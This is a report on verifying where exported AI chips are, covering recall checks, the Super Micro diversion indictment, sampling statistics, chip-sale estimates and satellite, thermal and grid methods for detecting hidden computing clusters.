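Cheating within the deadline is physically possible, because a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only a few hours. But the owner does not know in advance which chips BIS will name, so a smuggler would need a buyer in China who would pull any module out of service on request, and a quick way to smuggle it back. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established courier such as DHL, whose records should show where it collected the parcel.

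Avellar and Grunewald argue that recalls would place little burden on owners because data centres already replace failed chips. But their evidence comes from A100s and H100s, and removing one chip from a liquid-cooled rack of 72 may interrupt more work. They suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. An embassy that wanted to attest a module would also need a test server, since a module cannot run outside a server.

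| Method | Cost and burden | Intrusiveness | Effectiveness, as Avellar and Grunewald rate it | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Low; software can do much of the reading | Nobody enters the site | Low | The papers agree |
| On-site inspection | High; travel, and staff time on both sides | Inspectors enter and see inventories | High | The sampled chips were there that day |
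| Fixed cameras | Mostly installation | Some access during set-up, then a remote view | Medium | Nobody visibly moved the racks |
| Directed walkthrough | Staff time at the site | Remote view of whatever the auditor requests | Medium | Staff could show the requested items live |
| Recall | Courier, embassy staff, a chip out of service | Nobody enters, but the owner gives up a chip | High | The owner could produce that chip at short notice |

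The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results, and the high rating for visits assumes that a replica cannot fool the inspector.

### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against the three men connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Each was charged with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Each also faced one count of conspiring to smuggle and one of conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

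The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1") order servers as if for its own use. According to prosecutors, Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while false documents named Company-1 as the end user.

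Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), the front company accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned over the two years.

The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica ("dummy") servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones, to satisfy Super Micro's compliance team. Super Micro audited one such warehouse in August 2025. Scannell (2026) reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that, according to the indictment, Sun sent photos and videos of staged servers to a compliance auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1.

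Some of the same replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before it, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. During the inspection, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm, according to Avellar and Grunewald. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates Sun's staging to December 2025 and adds that he allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer about servers already in China.

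Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three original conspiracy charges and a fourth, conspiring to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that Liaw's trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

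Super Micro itself is not a defendant. It said in August that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. On 13 November Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was also investigating the company and had received only limited cooperation, which Super Micro disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

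### Switching the chips on

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet, look for signs of tampering on labels and physically probe the equipment to confirm it works. A better replica might have working lights and fans, so the most reliable test is attestation.

An inspector on site can also prevent the owner from forwarding the challenge to a chip somewhere else. The inspector chooses a server, disconnects it from every outside network, has it switched on and sends the challenge from a laptop. If the reply carries the right signature, the registered chip is almost certainly in the room.

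This would be awkward in a warehouse like Company-1's, where crated servers may not have enough power or cooling. The inspector could seal a few crates and follow them to a data centre for testing. Each check would then take much longer, so the sample size matters.

The surveillance footage is also useful evidence because it showed Sun arranging everything that appeared in his photos. An inspector who could review a month of recordings before a visit would be harder to deceive than one who saw the warehouse for an afternoon.

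### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share *p* of a large stock is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* chips, chosen at random. The chance that every one of them is present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% are missing, the chance that 59 random checks all succeed is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The inspector therefore has a 95% chance of finding a gap. The required number rises as the missing share falls:

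| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the number of random checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing share. That means 59 checks if 5% of the chips are missing and 299 if 1% are. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 checks are about as effective for a million chips as for 10,000. Recalling 299 chips from a fleet of 100,000 would involve fewer chips than the fleet's ordinary replacements in a year.

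The inspector has to draw the sample from the list of chips that should be there, because picking chips at random from the racks will never turn up a missing one. At the Malaysian data centre whose books were 215 chips short of 9,915, about 137 draws from the list would give a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If a chip can't be found, the sensible response is a full count, since one gap can be a clerical error.

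The formula also assumes that each draw is independent. If 5% of the servers have been removed whole, an inspector who checks all 64 chips in eight random servers has made only eight independent draws and has a 34% chance of finding a gap. Checking 59 chips spread over the whole site takes more walking but is much more likely to find one.

The formula's most important assumption is that checking a missing chip always reveals that it is missing. If inspectors recognise only one replica in ten, a 5% gap is as hard to find as a 0.5% gap and requires 598 checks. If they recognise none, no number of checks will find the gap. Such a large share of the chips was allegedly missing from Company-1's warehouses that a handful of checks would probably have been enough, if the inspector had chosen the servers and switched them on. One reason to sample each holder separately, rather than all exported chips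 together, is that a front company that has shipped nearly everything onwards will fail almost immediately.

### What BIS can inspect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officers abroad to make end-use checks, which are visits to companies that receive controlled goods. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled item, not just chips. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, roughly 17 for each check.

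Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. In 2025 there were only 11 of these officers, and dozens of countries had none assigned to them, according to an amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026). Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives the number as 12, with a plan for 30. Twelve officers would have had to make about 135 checks each, more than two a week, often in several countries.

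The number has probably grown since. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a legal commentary on the fiscal year 2027 budget request, describes a rise from 25 officers to more than 65. The request would increase BIS's budget from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Company-1 alone allegedly bought servers worth more than ten times that $235 million. Forty more officers would help a lot, but if each check meant powering on dozens of servers, even 65 officers could not visit every large site regularly.

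### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald would therefore let BIS accredit private auditors, an idea that Grunewald and Onni Aarne developed in a separate IAPS report. The auditors could review documents, visit sites, direct video walkthroughs and make the random selections for recalls. BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, keep the results in its own database and send its own officers only to suspicious cases. It would need far fewer new staff than if it did all the inspections itself.

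An auditor who depends on exporters or data centres for fees has a reason not to find missing chips. An exporter may not want a thorough auditor either, since it could lose a large customer if the auditor finds a problem. The entertainment that Company-1 allegedly provided shows that the site under inspection can also corrupt an audit, even when someone else commissioned it.

In 2024 a Super Micro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion, although, as Gerut points out, the alleged scheme was already running. If one in 20 of the company's export transactions involved the front company, the same as the front company's share of revenue, a random sample of 11 would have had only a 43% chance of including any of them. A reviewer who found one would still have had to recognize that the papers were forged.

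BIS could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a pool funded by exporters, so that clients couldn't dismiss auditors they disliked. It could also rotate auditors between sites and repeat some of their work. If BIS repeated one audit in ten, chosen at random, an auditor who had signed 29 false reports would have a 95% chance of having at least one rechecked. At 5,000 audits a year, this would require 500 extra visits, more than a quarter of the number of checks BIS made in 2025. BIS officers would still have to switch the chips on during those visits.

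## Chips already sold without tracking

An inspector who samples chips at random needs a list of the chips that should be at the site. No authority has such a list for the AI chips that companies have already bought. The most detailed public substitute is a set of estimates from Epoch AI, which put total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures a chip's computing power in H100-equivalents, by comparing its peak number of 8-bit operations with the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and an H20, the weakened chip Nvidia made for China, as 0.15.

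The table adds up the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, with a later figure for Amazon. The Nvidia, Google and AMD rows stop in autumn 2025, and the others run to the end of the year.

| Maker and chips | Millions of chips | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100, A800) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5 | 6.4 |
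| Google TPU | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 |

These rows total about 17 million H100-equivalents, and the missing weeks of 2025 account for most of the remaining 3 million. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter at 2.96 million. Makers sold about two-thirds of the 20 million during 2025, so most of the installed base is fairly new.

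### How the totals are made

Chipmakers seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI mostly estimates them from revenue. Its *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly computing revenue, subtracts a small amount for software and cloud services, and splits the rest among chip generations using executives' remarks to investors. It then divides each generation's revenue by an estimated average price.

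Estimates of how many chips have been sold depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200, which would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company shipped 4 million of these chips and 3 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, slightly above his figure for the H100 and H200 and about 15% below his figure for Blackwell.

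Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the company that arranges their manufacture. Epoch adds up the costs of the silicon, the memory, the advanced packaging that joins the two, and final assembly, then adds Broadcom's margin. It estimates that the v6e model costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and that Google pays about $4,100 for it. Epoch then divides Google's spending, roughly $12 billion in 2025, by prices like this one to estimate the number of chips.

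Supplier data provide a separate check on chip sales. Morgan Stanley used the packaging capacity TSMC had allocated to Amazon's chips to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025, which fits Amazon's later statement that it had 1.4 million in total. Epoch also uses memory and packaging supply to judge that the makers it leaves out, such as Intel, Microsoft and Meta, account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. These checks help a verifier because a chipmaker that understated its sales would also need its suppliers to understate theirs.

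Production estimates are less reliable for Huawei. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Epoch estimated 800,000. Epoch suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, leaving out those that used silicon from TSMC or imported memory.

Most of Epoch AI's ranges for a given chip and quarter span a factor of about two, and its central estimates can change substantially. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million because of Amazon's disclosure. Two months earlier, new assumptions about which TPU models Google was buying had raised Epoch's estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

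Errors this large make it impossible to find diverted chips by subtracting declared chips from estimated sales. The almost 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted or missing are only 1.5% of the estimated 20 million, far less than the uncertainty in that estimate. To compare chips sold with chips declared, a government would need the makers' own sales records.

### Who holds them

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google alone owns about a quarter of the total, and Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Everyone else, including the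 neoclouds, owns roughly the remaining quarter.

The split among Nvidia's customers is an estimate. Nvidia says hyperscalers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data divides that half using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending.

Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to know where it is, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not break down ownership by country. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server builder, so some chips counted as sold are still on their way to an owner.

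MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives the United States 75% and China 15% of "frontier AI compute". The Chinese share is about three times Epoch's ownership figure, even though the newsletter's chart cites Epoch as one of its sources. The two figures probably cover different things, perhaps large clusters in one case and all chips sold in the other. Neither shows how many chips of a given model are in a particular country, such as H100s in Malaysia.

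### What the old chips can do

Blackwell chips are the easiest to bring into a registry, because they can already attest through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. They make up about a quarter of the Nvidia chips in the table but more than half of the computing power.

Hopper chips are more numerous, but they would need new firmware and, in many data centres, changes to the servers. About 1.6 million are H20s and H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. That leaves about 4.3 million H100s and H200s that might be updatable.

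A registry would have to rely on serial numbers and inspections for the million Ampere chips, as it would for now with Google's and Amazon's chips. The latter are less of a concern because Google and Amazon own almost all of the chips they designed.

Scher and Thiergart suggest installing a second processor beside each chip that cannot attest, to answer location checks. But this processor would prove only its own location, so the two would need to share an enclosure that reveals tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures as something engineers still have to design. It also proposes retrofitting network taps and power sensors, which would mainly show what the chips are computing.

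Fingerprinting doesn't solve the problem either, because Tee and Happel's method needs a fingerprint taken before the sale. If the owner supplied the first fingerprint, the registry's operators could not be sure which chip had produced it.

Other chips are hard to track because of who owns them. Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market and Huawei's Ascends together come to about 3 million, a sixth of all the chips in the table, though only about 6% of the computing power. Most of these Nvidia chips were exported lawfully, so their owners have no duty to register them with an American agency and little reason to volunteer.

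### Bringing them in

A registry of old chips should start from the makers' records, because one that started from owners' declarations would omit any chip whose owner did not declare it. Nvidia could supply the serial number of every data-centre chip it has sold, and the registry could open an entry for each one with the holder marked "unknown". Owners' declarations would then fill in some of the holders, and the entries still marked "unknown" would give investigators a list of chips to trace.

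The sales records needed to trace unknown holders are also getting old. Nvidia shipped the first H100s in autumn 2022, so the five-year limitation period for export violations will start to expire on those sales in autumn 2027.

Declarations by large cloud companies would cover the most computing power for the least effort. Five companies could account for 71% of the computing power, and they already keep inventories for their accountants. The rule would have to state who reports, because some AI companies own data centres jointly with investors, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. Requiring the operator of each building to report and name the owner would avoid counting chips twice. But these large companies are also among the owners least likely to smuggle chips, so their declarations would cover little of the smuggling risk.

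A government could also make firmware updates mandatory. This would suit Hopper chips in ordinary data centres, but the owner has to install the update. Owners whose servers have no outside connection can keep the old firmware indefinitely, and customers whose licences did not require updates may dispute a new requirement. IAPS also describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working or slows down if its location cannot be verified. Including region locking in an update would give even honest owners a reason to refuse it.

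Warranty conditions would put little pressure on owners. At the measured replacement rate of about 0.45% a year and a price of $25,000, free replacement is worth about $110 per chip per year. Someone hiding an H100 that a buyer in China would pay $30,000 for could easily do without it. Software support is probably worth more, and being able to buy new chips more still. Nvidia's requirement that overseas neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence depends on their wanting to remain customers. Nvidia could extend the requirement to the older chips those companies hold, but for Hoppers it would see only serial numbers.

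An amnesty would let owners register chips without penalty for past breaches, such as an unlicensed resale between two Singaporean companies. It should cover only chips that the maker shipped before the government announced the scheme, because covering later shipments would encourage people to break the rules before the deadline. A ban on reselling or repairing unregistered chips after the deadline would give owners a reason to register, since it would reduce the value of unregistered chips and lead honest buyers to ask for proof of registration. An amnesty would do little about smuggled chips in Shenzhen, because the United States is unlikely to license them there and their holders are unlikely to send them back.

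### The dilution argument

Some of these chips will never enter a registry, but their share of the world's computing power should shrink as companies install new ones. Suppose that makers track every new chip from some starting date, when the stock of computing power is *C*, and that the total then grows *g*-fold each year. After *t* years the total is *C* × *g*ᵗ. The untracked part is still at most *C*, so its share is at most:

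1 / *g*ᵗ

If the stock of AI computing power triples each year, the untracked share falls to a third after one year and 11% after two. Epoch estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), and the whole stock appears to have roughly tripled in 2025. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a New York Times report, based on Epoch's research, that the number of AI chips will double about every nine months, or grow 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips grows more slowly than their computing power because each generation is faster.

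| Growth a year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |

Registering chips already sold reduces the untracked share faster than waiting for new, tracked chips to dilute it. If the five hyperscalers declared the 71% of the existing stock they hold, the untracked share would start at 29% instead of 100%. With the stock growing 3.3-fold a year, dilution alone would take about a year to achieve the same reduction.

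The dilution argument depends on growth continuing. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, nearly a third of the stock would still be untracked after three years. A treaty that capped chip production could itself slow growth this much, so dilution would help least when states most needed an accurate count.

The untracked share of computing power can fall toward zero only if every new chip is tracked. If total computing power grows *g*-fold each year and a share *u* of new computing power escapes tracking, the untracked share after *t* years is *u* + (1 − *u*)/*g*ᵗ, which never falls below *u*. Huawei made about 3% of the computing power in Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025. If only Huawei's chips stayed outside the system, the untracked share would be about 12% after two years of 3.3-fold annual growth and would eventually settle near 3%.

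Selling tracked chips reduces the untracked share of the world's stock but not the number of untracked chips. Epoch thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, so some sold in 2025 could still be working in 2031. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would reach about 218 million in two years. If tracking covered all chips sold after 2025, only about 9% of that stock would be untracked, but that could still be 20 million H100-equivalents. Starting tracking a year later would leave about 66 million untracked.

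Even a small share of the total stock can be dangerous. IAPS cites a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, that required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. That is 0.5% of the 2025 stock and would be less than 0.05% if the stock grew to 218 million, but the cluster could do the same work in either case. Better algorithms would let it do more, and Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties for verification.

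As total computing power grows, the chips already sold without tracking become a smaller share of it. How much this helps depends on the rule. If the aim is to keep a rival's computing power well below America's, the untracked stock matters less each year because its relative size is shrinking. If a treaty forbids training above a fixed amount of computation, the absolute size of the stock matters, and growth elsewhere doesn't reduce it. Verifiers would then have to search for the missing chips or wait for them to wear out.

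## Detecting large clusters by power, heat and satellite images

Searching for undeclared chips mostly means looking for the buildings that house them. A chip in a crate gives off nothing that a distant observer could detect, but a large running cluster uses as much electricity as a town and turns almost all of it into heat, which the operator needs cooling equipment to remove. Before the cluster can run, someone has to build the halls, connect them to a power supply and bring in thousands of servers.

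### How much power a cluster draws

An H100 draws about 0.7 kW, and the rest of the server and the network switches roughly double that. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the other equipment. With efficient cooling, 1.5 kW per chip is a fair round figure for a whole site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, assume about 1 kW. The table uses 1.5 kW, but its descriptions of cooling equipment for the three smaller sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who study how enforcement weakens as clusters get smaller.

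| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Also found at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Shops and offices |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Factories, ordinary data centres |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Many such rows, with dedicated substations | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |

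Newer chips do more work per watt. One site in Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, an annotated collection of data-centre images, has an estimated 151,000 H100-equivalents and 133 MW of computing equipment, or about 0.9 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling. A 10 MW building could hold about 6,700 H100s or, ignoring cooling, newer chips equivalent to about 11,000. If the smallest detectable site stays at 10 MW, the computing power that an undetected site can hold will grow with each chip generation.

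### Visible-light images

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts need images with a resolution of 50 cm or finer to recognise the main features of a data centre, meaning each pixel covers a square of ground no more than 50 cm wide. They look for a large hall with a flat, pale roof, a substation, rows of identical backup generators and cooling towers with fans several feet across. To see the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers, they need a resolution finer than 30 cm. A similar hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

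Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing all of Malaysia once, about 330,000 km², would cost about $5 million. A government could afford that, but few research groups could. Research groups can use the European Space Agency's free 10-metre images to notice cleared ground and new roads, then buy sharper images of a few places.

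The Federation doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres without knowing where to look, because the buildings may look too generic to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a more encouraging test by Joshua Clymer, whose program sorts satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

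Clusters below about 5 to 10 MW are harder to detect because cooling towers make economic sense only above that size. Cooling towers also usually serve big buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A hall for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 m², so a row of cooling towers beside it looks out of place. An evader could make the towers less conspicuous by putting the cluster in a much larger building.

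Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. A national search would also flag many legitimate data centres. They cite a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Even a perfect detector would flag all of them, and the verifier would have to match each one to a declaration.

### Thermal and radar images

Thermal cameras can help show whether a building is in use. The Landsat 8 satellite has a thermal resolution of 100 m, so a 2,000 m² hall fills a fifth of one pixel and its warmth blends with that of its surroundings. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 m, so the same hall would cover about 160 pixels.

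*Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, published by *Space.com*, includes a SatVu image at that resolution of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where the largest facility uses 700 MW, nearly 50 times as much as 10,000 H100s. The image is good evidence that thermal cameras can detect very large sites, but not that they can detect a 15 MW one. Bitcoin mines are also likely to be confused with AI clusters, because mining machines give off the same kind of heat as AI chips. Steel and cement plants are hot too, and SatVu hopes to monitor them with the same technology, according to DataCentreNews UK. Heat is therefore most informative when it contradicts a declaration, for example when the owner has described the building as an empty warehouse.

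Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, which often blocks other satellite images of tropical countries. The echoes show the shape of structures but not their temperature, so radar is most useful for following construction. The smallest site it can detect depends on the size of the building works rather than on the power supply. Radar may detect nothing if an owner fits out an existing building.

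Visible images are also more useful during construction, because a building site changes every month while a finished data centre looks much the same from year to year. Analysts who start late can partly make up for it by checking archived images of a suspected building's foundations, which sometimes show how the owner planned to arrange the racks.

### Grid and permit records

AI training runs day and night, so a cluster's electricity use hardly varies, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. A utility could search its meter records for large, steady loads, but it would also find smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average mine, at 75 MW, draws as much power as 50,000 H100s.

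Meter records are reliable only if the utility that supplies them is, so a treaty partner that distrusts the state controlling the utility needs another source of data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests obtaining grid data through espionage or installing devices that measure activity on the grid.

An owner can also avoid the grid by generating power on site, but the generators are visible from above. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. Aerial photographs taken by March 2025 and publicised in April showed 35 turbines. By October, after public complaints, a satellite image showed 12.

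Researchers can use building permits and company filings to identify projects before construction starts. The energy-data firm Cleanview found more than 500 planned American data centres this way, although its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that there is no public list and that developers often operate through opaque holding companies. Meta, for example, used the name Wildcat LLC. Researchers can often identify the developers behind such names in a country that publishes its records, but a government hiding a cluster would not publish them.

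### Deliveries and staff

Customs records may show servers and other key components arriving in a country. Investigators can also compare the number of chips sold with the number held by known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that known companies probably hold all but about a million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold, and they treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is too loose to help much, since a 100,000-chip cluster would be a tenth that size. It also holds only if known owners are not hiding any of their own chips.

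People are a better source of evidence on sites that satellites cannot identify. Builders, electricians, technicians and researchers may all know enough to report a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work as main layers of verification, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. How well the human sources work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A 1,000-chip site needs far fewer staff than a 100,000-chip one, so these sources also work less well at smaller sites.

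Intercepting a site's external internet traffic would reveal less. During training, the chips exchange most of their data inside the building, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Sensors that pick up noise or ground vibration from cooling equipment have to be close to the site, so they could help confirm a suspected underground cluster but would not be practical for searching a whole country.

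### Estimates of real sites

Epoch AI estimates the power of American data centres mainly from their cooling equipment, which is hard to hide (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Its researchers identify the type of equipment, count the units and use typical performance figures to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From this they estimate the site's total power, which they compare with permits and hardware specifications. They cannot see how fast the fans are turning, and some Amazon designs show no clear cooling equipment.

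The method estimated Colossus's power capacity at 200 to 500 MW. The published capacity was 300 MW, which is also what the site's 200,000 chips would need at 1.5 kW each. The range included the published figure, but an inspector who had only the estimate could not tell whether the site held 130,000 H100s or 330,000.

The site's substations gave a closer figure. The local utility had published the first substation's capacity as 150 MW, and later images showed a third of about the same size. The Federation inferred that the third could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement. This was not a blind test, because the utility had made that announcement months before the image the Federation analysed, and the Federation's estimate relied on the utility's figure for the first substation.

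Images can be more reliable than an owner's account of progress. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. The company first promised a working site by autumn 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

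In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, another xAI site near Memphis, as the world's largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW. According to TechSpot, Epoch's earlier assessment combined satellite images of batteries, and of gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, with Musk's statement that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs were running. Researchers would not have such a statement for a secret site. The sites Epoch had catalogued by the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's study held only about 15% of the world's AI chips, even though Epoch had focused on the largest sites.

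### What the images cannot show

Satellite images don't show which chips are in a building, who owns them or what they are computing. The Federation reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips are hard to determine from images. Cooling equipment indicates the most heat a site can remove, which may be well above what it produces today.

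Some details in satellite images suggest whether a site is running. Epoch looks for cars by the entrances and coloured smears on the cooling fans. The smears appear because some satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between. But spinning fans look the same whether the machines beneath them are training an AI model, serving a bank or mining Bitcoin. A verifier can therefore use an image as a reason to ask for an inspection, but an inspector would have to identify the chips.

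### Could a large cluster stay hidden?

Teague and colleagues examined in detail the seabed as a hiding place for a large cluster. Their hypothetical cluster has 100,000 H100s in 75 to 100 sealed pods at a depth of about 35 m, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares and connected to the shore by a power cable. Each pod would draw 2 MW, more than any independently verified underwater pod has drawn.

They first asked whether the waste heat would warm the surface enough for a satellite to notice. The rise in temperature is roughly:

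Δ*T* = *P* / (*c* × *v* × *w* × *h*)

Here *P* is the heat released, *c* the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, *v* the speed of the current, *w* the width of the cluster and *h* the depth to which the heat mixes. For 200 MW, a width of 100 m and a mixing depth of 10 m, a current of 0.17 m/s limits the warming to about 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster, so a satellite would probably not detect the heat. In a calm lake, where the water might move at 0.005 m/s, 150 MW spread over a width of 300 m would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer.

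Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 km of the pods, usually inside the suspected country's territorial waters. They would pick up a hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, much like the hum from wind farms and pumping stations.

Construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Satellites can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the pods.

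Maintenance might be an even greater obstacle. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many common repairs involve unplugging or cleaning network parts by hand, so the operator would have to install many spares or keep sending ships, which satellites could see.

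Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could hide such a cluster but would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building on land. That seems right, although they discuss land sites only briefly and do not calculate the odds that a search would find one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that verifiers could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. They also note that public research reveals little about what intelligence agencies can detect.

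The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before an agreement, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents of the stock at the end of 2025. The estimate, quoted in a reader's comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, depends on a model of a hypothetical future, and the post describes substantial uncertainty and disagreement within the team.

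### Splitting and disguising a site

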